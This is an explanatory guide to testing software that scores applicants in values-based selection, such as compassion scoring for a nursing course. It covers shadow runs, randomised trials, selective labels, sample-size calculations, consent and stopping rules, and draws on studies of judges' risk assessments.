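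An employer with only 60 hours can give each application three minutes. It would do better to shorten the form than to ask selectors to read faster. With a limit of 400 words, a selector could read a statement in just over a minute and a half and have nearly as long to score it. Applicants would also spend less time writing.

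## How to test a tool in a live selection round

Staff on a nursing course who are considering software that scores applicants for compassion need to know whether the score predicts any outcome they care about, whether it predicts better than the admissions tutors do, and whether tutors decide better when they can see it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate these questions when reviewing the risk scores that judges use, because the answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a score could predict better than the tutors but have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

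The six steps below begin with tests that can't affect applicants, so most bad tools should fail before they do any harm.

| Step | What the course learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the values and outcomes in writing | Whether its selectors agree on what they want | Anything about the tool |
| 2. Run the tool on a past round that two people read again | Whether the tool agrees with readers as well as they agree with each other | Whether it copes with new applicants |
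| 3. Make a shadow run | Whether it works on this year's applicants, and how often selectors would disagree with it | How selectors react to it |
| 4. Randomise what selectors see | How the tool changes decisions and working time | Whether the people chosen turn out better |
| 5. Follow up the people chosen | How they turn out | How the rejected applicants would have done |
| 6. Publish | Whether other programmes find the same | Whether the result will survive the next software update |

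### Fixing the values and outcomes first

Before anyone sees a result, the course should write down the qualities it wants, their weights, the outcomes it will measure and when it will measure them. Five outcomes and four groups of applicants give 20 comparisons. If the tool has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). Naming one main outcome in advance prevents the course from picking whichever comparison came out best.

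*Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, calls choosing that outcome perhaps the greatest challenge, because there is no consensus on what a good doctor is. Researchers often rely on supervisors' ratings, but a supervisor may prefer an obliging nurse to one who reports a colleague's mistakes. The course could also use patients' accounts of their care and the share of students still enrolled after two years, and say in advance what it will do if the outcomes conflict.

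The course should also decide how bad a wrongful rejection is compared with a wrongful admission. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender, who loses money when a borrower defaults but leaves the applicant to bear the harm of refusing a loan that would have been repaid. Similarly, an unkind nurse harms patients and colleagues, whereas a wrongful rejection harms only the applicant. A course that never writes down a figure for the harm of wrongful rejection will probably treat it as zero.

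### A past round and a shadow run

For the second step, the course might take 150 applications from last year, remove the decisions, and have two tutors rate each one independently. If the tutors' ratings correlate with each other at 0.60 and with the tool's scores at 0.55, the tool agrees with the tutors almost as well as they agree with each other. Last year's decisions are a poorer standard, because they may reflect interviews or a shortage of places, and a single decision doesn't show how much tutors disagree. The course should also check that the vendor didn't train the tool on these applications, because that would make the tool look better than it is.

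Software can score old applications at any time, but measuring its effect on selectors requires a trial with two groups, one that sees the scores and one that doesn't. Once a tutor has made a decision with the score on her screen, it is too late to find out what she would have decided without it.

The first step is a shadow run, in which the tool runs during a live selection round but selectors don't see its output. This tests the tool on the current year's applications, including badly scanned forms and chatbot-written essays, and shows how many decisions it could change at most. If selectors already agree with the tool on 95% of applicants, following every recommendation would change only 5% of their decisions. Somebody outside the panel should hold the scores and have a rule for handling plain factual mistakes, such as a selector overlooking a certificate. The fairest rule is to record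 the selector's original decision for the study and then correct the mistake.

### What to measure once selectors see the tool

Write D(shown) = 1 if selectors would shortlist an applicant with the tool's output in view and 0 if they wouldn't, and define D(hidden) in the same way without it. The effect of showing the tool at all is

E[D(shown) − D(hidden)]

where E is the average over applicants. Each applicant reveals only one of the two values. If chance decides which, the difference between the two groups' shortlisting rates estimates the effect. Rates of 27% and 25% would imply an effect of 2 percentage points.

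An average effect near zero can hide changes that cancel out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decided whether arrested people had to deposit cash to go free before trial. The judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation if the case number was even. The judge required no cash in 705 of 948 cases with the assessment and 705 of 943 without it, practically no difference. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the assessment and 69.9% without it. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be chance. The assessment made some decisions harsher and others more lenient.

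A selection trial should therefore estimate the effect separately for applicants whom the tool recommends and those it doesn't, which requires recording the tool's advice in the hidden group too. Four other quantities are worth measuring:

| Quantity | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on advice | Share of right advice that selectors accept, and share of wrong advice that they reject | A selector who accepts everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so neither means much alone |
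| Agreement between selectors | Correlation between two selectors' ratings of the same applicants | It rises if both copy the tool |
| Selection rates by group | Effect of showing the tool on women, men and other groups | Differences between groups are much harder to detect than an overall effect |
| Time | Minutes per file, and days from application to decision | Faster reading may mean less checking, and the time saved may reappear as a queue elsewhere |

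### Decisions with no correct answer

Counting right and wrong advice about compassion requires correct answers to compare it with, so the course also needs measures that work without them.

Algorithmic sensitivity, from the American admissions trial, is one such measure. The course can also check whether the tool shifts the weights implied by tutors' decisions, as risk scores did in Green and Chen's experiment.

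A blind comparison comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. Suppose two tutors read each application, one with the tool and one without, and they reach opposite decisions on 60 applicants. A third tutor reads those 60 files and judges which decision fits the rubric better, without knowing which one was made with the tool. If the tool makes no difference, the third tutor should prefer the decision made with it about 30 times. Forty would be good evidence that the tool helps tutors apply the rubric. The rubric could still be wrong, and a third tutor who shares the others' prejudices won't notice them.

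### Counting mistakes nobody sees

When the course can observe a later outcome, it can do so only for the applicants who were chosen. This problem is called **selective labels**, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school and job admissions among the settings where it happens. The problem gets worse if a vendor retrains its tool on those outcomes, because each new version learns only from people the previous one helped to select.

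Imai and colleagues' framework addresses part of the problem by sorting people according to what they would do under each decision. "Safe" defendants would commit no crime even if released, "preventable" ones would commit one only if released, and "risky" ones would commit one either way. A helpful assessment makes the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, but if detention never makes a crime more likely, a randomised trial can show whether the assessment made the judge stricter or more lenient, on average, with each type. Estimating the size of the change also requires assuming that the records include everything relevant the judge knew. This is doubtful because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, so Imai and colleagues also calculate how much hidden information would alter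 their results.

Admissions are simpler in one respect. Rejected applicants can't drop out of the course, so there are only two types of applicant, those who would finish if admitted and those who would leave. A helpful tool shifts places from applicants who would leave to applicants who would finish.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can compare the number of mistakes in a trial's two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom *F* would finish the course if admitted. Nobody knows *F*, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance.

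| Per 1,000 applicants | Tool hidden | Tool shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted and finished | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Admitted and left (wrongful admission) | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Rejected but would have finished (wrongful rejection) | *F* − 80 | *F* − 85 | −5 |

*F* cancels out, so showing selectors the tool prevents 10 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. If the course counts a wrongful rejection half as much as a wrongful admission, the benefit is 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. When both groups have the same number of places, as here, this weight changes the size of the benefit but not whether it is positive or negative. The weight matters more when the tool also changes how many people get in. In Dane County, the assessment moved the judge's decisions towards its recommendations but did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes.

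The calculation assumes that the tool affects applicants only through the decision. If teaching staff see that a new student scored 3 for resilience and give her extra help, she may finish because of the help, and her result is then weak evidence about the admissions decision. The course should keep the scores away from anyone who teaches or assesses the students.

### Testing the tool against the selectors

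Testing whether the tool would do better by itself is harder. Suppose that in the hidden group, where tutors admitted 100 applicants and 80 finished, the tool would also have chosen 100. Tutors admitted 60 of the tool's choices, and 51 of those finished. They rejected the other 40, so nobody knows how those applicants would have done. The tool's choices would have produced 51 graduates if all 40 had left and 91 if all 40 had finished, so the tool could be much worse than the tutors or somewhat better.

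Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such bounds by using outcomes from both groups of the trial. In Dane County, the narrower bounds showed that always following the recommendation would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judge made. But the judge released three-quarters of defendants without cash bail, so their outcomes could be observed. A course that admits one applicant in ten would have outcomes for a much smaller share of people, and its bounds may be too wide to use.

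Drawing lots among borderline applicants supplies some of the missing outcomes, though none for applicants far below the line. If the course fills its last 20 places by lot from 50 applicants, the 20 admitted are a random sample of all 50, including those the tool would have turned down. If 80% of them complete the course, the margin of error on that rate is about 18 percentage points, falling to about 8 after five annual draws. The draw is most informative among applicants on whom tutors and the tool disagree, provided that everyone in it meets the minimum standard.

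Another remedy compares lenient and strict selectors. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one version, called contraction. Suppose two tutors each receive 500 randomly assigned applications, and one admits 100 while the other admits 50. We remove the 50 students with the lowest tool scores from the lenient tutor's 100, then compare the completion rates of the remaining 50 and the strict tutor's 50. If the remaining 50 have a higher completion rate, the tool was better than the strict tutor at deciding whom to leave out.

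Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared strict and lenient résumé screeners at a large American company that assigned applicants for professional jobs to screeners at random. The applicants whom strict screeners sent to interview were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient screeners sent, so the strict screeners' extra rejections had not improved the group. This measure may reflect interviewers' tastes as well as applicants' ability.

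This method works best when selectors look for the same qualities and differ only in how strict they are. In values-based selection, they may also differ in which qualities they look for. A tutor who is strict about grades and one who is lenient because she values caring experience will admit different kinds of people, so comparing them will mix up differences in strictness with differences in values.

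A third approach gives extra weight to admitted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which this produces an exact answer. The records must contain whatever links selection to later outcomes, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of selection. Li and colleagues consider the first condition realistic for their screeners, who saw little except the résumé. It is much less realistic after an interview. The second condition fails if, for example, a course has never admitted anyone without a reference, because no admitted student resembles the applicants who lack one.

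De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. For example, if every tutor would reject a certain kind of applicant, researchers could assume that those applicants would have done badly. This assumption might be reasonable for spotting a serious illness, but for judging values it would treat a prejudice shared by all the tutors as a fact about the applicants.

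The course can also use outcomes that arrive sooner. MIT Solve found that among the projects its tool had passed, those with higher scores tended to get higher ratings from human reviewers at the next stage. This check is useful, but it leaves out every project the tool rejected.

### When applicants compete for the same places

When the number of places is fixed, one applicant's treatment can affect another's result, which most trials assume doesn't happen. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and for a random half the tutors see an AI summary that makes applicants sound slightly better. Tutors then admit 60 people from that half and 40 from the other. The admission rates are 12% and 8%, so the tool appears to raise an applicant's chance by 4 percentage points. But this is only an advantage over applicants without summaries. It would disappear if the course used the tool for everyone,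 because the course would still admit 100 people, a rate of 10%.

One solution is to give each half its own 50 places and rank the halves separately. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) studied a similar problem in online advertising, where both halves of an experiment drew on the same advertiser's budget. Separate budgets made the bias much smaller but didn't remove it. With separate places, the two admission rates are equal by design, so the course would compare who got in, how they did later and how long the work took. It could also compare the ratings tutors gave before anyone ranked the applicants.

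In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and colleagues expected this problem to be negligible with 19,545 applicants. That is reasonable for their question, because changing one applicant's score barely affects thousands of others, but it would not be reasonable in a study of what happens when a university introduces scores for everyone.

Staff time can create the same dependence. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier and Jónasson, 2024) models services in which people may have to wait for limited staff, and shows that adding participants without adding staff can shrink the measured benefit. A tool that flags files for a second reading might work well in a trial with 40 flagged files but badly in a full round with 400, if one tutor does all the second readings. The trial should run with the staffing the course will have afterwards.

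### Randomising selectors instead of applicants

If a tutor sees scores on only some files, the scores can change how she reads all of them. She may learn what the tool scores highly and look for it in every file, or she may ignore the scores to treat everyone alike. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analyze how this affects a trial.

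In one of their models, people follow a tool more when they see it more often. Suppose the tool would shortlist an extra 10 of every 100 applicants. When a tutor disagrees with it, her chance of following it is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of files on which she sees a score. If the trial shows her scores on half her files, the chance is 0.4 and the measured effect is 4 points. After adoption she would see scores on every file, so the chance would be 0.6 and the effect would be 6 points. The trial therefore underestimates the effect by a third. In another model, people stop responding when a tool raises too many alerts, so the trial overestimates the effect.

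These are models, and when Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the assessment in one case affected the judge's decision in another, they found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test couldn't have detected the problem they describe, because it reordered the cases but kept the judge's share of cases with an assessment at about half.

The alternative is to randomise by selector, so that some tutors always see the scores and others never do. If a panel discusses applicants together, the whole panel has to be in one group, because a member who has seen a score may pass it on without meaning to. Randomising by selector or panel is better for deciding whether to adopt the tool, while randomising by applicant is better for finding out whether a particular score sways a decision.

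Reactions to a decision support tool also change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with this change. They divide the total effect into an immediate effect, when someone first uses the tool, and a habituation effect from having used it before. For example, if a tool at first produces four more good decisions per 100 but growing complacency removes three of them, the total effect is one more good decision per 100. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. A negative skilling effect would mean that using the tool had made people worse at deciding alone.

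Their proposed trial can estimate all of these. Some selectors have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different points. A trial with five periods needs at least 10 selectors to cover every pattern, and far more for a reliable answer, so it suits a national health service better than a single university.

### How many applicants a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power at 5% significance. This means that if the effect is as large as they specify, they have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no effect, a 5% chance of a false alarm. When applicants are randomised individually and the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

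*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Rate with tool hidden | Rate with tool shown | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | about 8,150 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 25% | 30% | about 1,250 |
| 25% | 37% | about 230 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many applicants. In each group, Lee and colleagues had about 7,150 applicants whose two scores differed. Their standard error was 0.33 points, so they could reliably detect an effect of about 0.9 points (2.8 × 0.33). Testing whether a tool affects men and women differently takes about four times as many applicants as testing for an overall effect of the same size, even if half the applicants are women.

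A fellowship with 400 applicants and a 25% shortlist has 200 in each group. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points, such as 31% against 19%. A tool could easily cost a group of applicants 5 points without the trial noticing. If the fellowship found nothing and announced that its tool had no effect on selection, it would be misleading people.

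Randomising by tutor requires a larger sample than randomising by file, because files read by the same tutor are not independent. If each tutor reads *m* files and a share *ρ* of the variation in decisions comes from differences between tutors, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 200 files per tutor and *ρ* = 0.02, the factor is 4.98. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would then take about 40,600 applicants and 203 tutors in each group. Tutors could instead use the tool in some weeks and not in others, in random order. This removes most of the effect of differences between tutors, but what they learn in one week may carry over to the next.

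### What a small programme can do

A small programme can learn more by having two selectors rate each application. Only one of them, chosen at random, sees the tool's score. Comparing the two ratings of each application removes the effect of differences between applicants, which are usually the largest source of noise.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and two selectors' ratings of the same applicant correlate at 0.5. The difference between the two ratings then has a standard deviation of 1 (√(2 − 2 × 0.5)). If each of 400 applications is read twice, the fellowship can detect an average shift of 0.14 points (2.8 × 1 / √400). With two separate groups of 200 and one reading each, it could detect only a shift of 0.28 points or more. The second readings take time, but they show how much selectors disagree. The programme should test separately for shifts among high-scoring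 and low-scoring applicants, since opposite shifts in the two groups could cancel out in the overall average.

Fictional applications inserted into the round can measure things that real ones can't, because the programme knows the facts in them. The programme attaches wrong advice to some and counts how often selectors notice. For instance, the tool might quote a sentence that isn't in the statement, or report three years of care work where the applicant described three months. Other fictional applications should come with correct advice, so that a selector can't score well by rejecting all the advice. Pairs that differ only in the applicant's name or age can show whether selectors treat groups differently.

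If selectors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 39% to 78%. That range is wide, but it rules out both near-perfect checking and almost none. Having five selectors read the same 20 files tells you more about the selectors, but it still covers only 20 kinds of error. At five minutes a file, the 100 readings take about eight hours in total.

Test applications must never take a place on the shortlist, so the programme should remove them before anyone ranks the applicants. They shouldn't all be excellent or dreadful, because that could shift the standard selectors apply to the next real applicant. The programme should plant errors only in fictional files, because a false statement in a real applicant's file could keep her from getting a place.

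### Consent, fairness and stopping

A research ethics committee approved Lee and colleagues' trial. The university's admissions leaders helped design it, and the researchers removed identifying details before analysing the data. Ethics approval doesn't settle what applicants should know.

Applicants can't refuse freely if they think refusing will harm their chances. The programme should tell everyone before they apply that it is comparing two ways of reading applications, and let anyone choose the ordinary reading without the selectors finding out who did. It should randomise only the applicants who don't choose it. Applicants needn't know which group they are in until the decisions are final, but they should be able to find out afterwards. Selectors are also taking part, so they should know that the programme will time their work and insert test files, and that it won't use the results in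 their appraisals. Otherwise they may read far more carefully during the trial than after it.

It is fair to start a trial only if nobody has good reason to think that one group will get worse treatment. If the shadow run showed that the tool misreads foreign transcripts, the programme should fix that first. It is fairer still to read every application twice, once with the tool and once without, and base the decision on the average of the two readings. A programme that can't do this could record each selector's first decision for the study, then protect applicants from some of the mistakes by having someone reread every file near the cut-off before the decision becomes final.

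The plan should name someone outside the panel who can stop the trial, and state the conditions for doing so. A single score attached to the wrong person's application is reason enough to pause. So is a large gap between groups, such as a shortlisting rate for disabled applicants that is 10 points lower with the tool than without it. In a small trial the gap may be chance, but rereading the files is a small burden compared with the harm of ignoring a real gap. Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the tool has no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of producing at least one. That risk is acceptable for a pause, but claiming from one early check that the tool works would need a much stricter threshold.

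Stopping the trial helps only if the programme can still undo the damage, so it should send no offers or rejections until the last check is complete. If the trial stops, selectors who haven't seen the scores should reread the applications that others used the tool to decide.

### Publishing the result

The programme should post its plan publicly before the round and report the results whatever they are. Other organisations need to know the software version, what selectors saw on screen, how long they had, and how many applicants and selectors took part. Counts for each trial group are more useful than a statement that the effect was "not significant", because other people can combine them with counts from other trials.

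If ten fellowships with 400 applicants each ran the same trial and pooled their counts, they would have 2,000 people in each group. At a 25% shortlisting rate, they could detect an effect of about 4 percentage points instead of 12, provided the tool has a similar effect in each programme. Small trials are worth running even when each is inconclusive alone, but only if the programmes agree on the measures before they start and publish all their results, including the disappointing ones.
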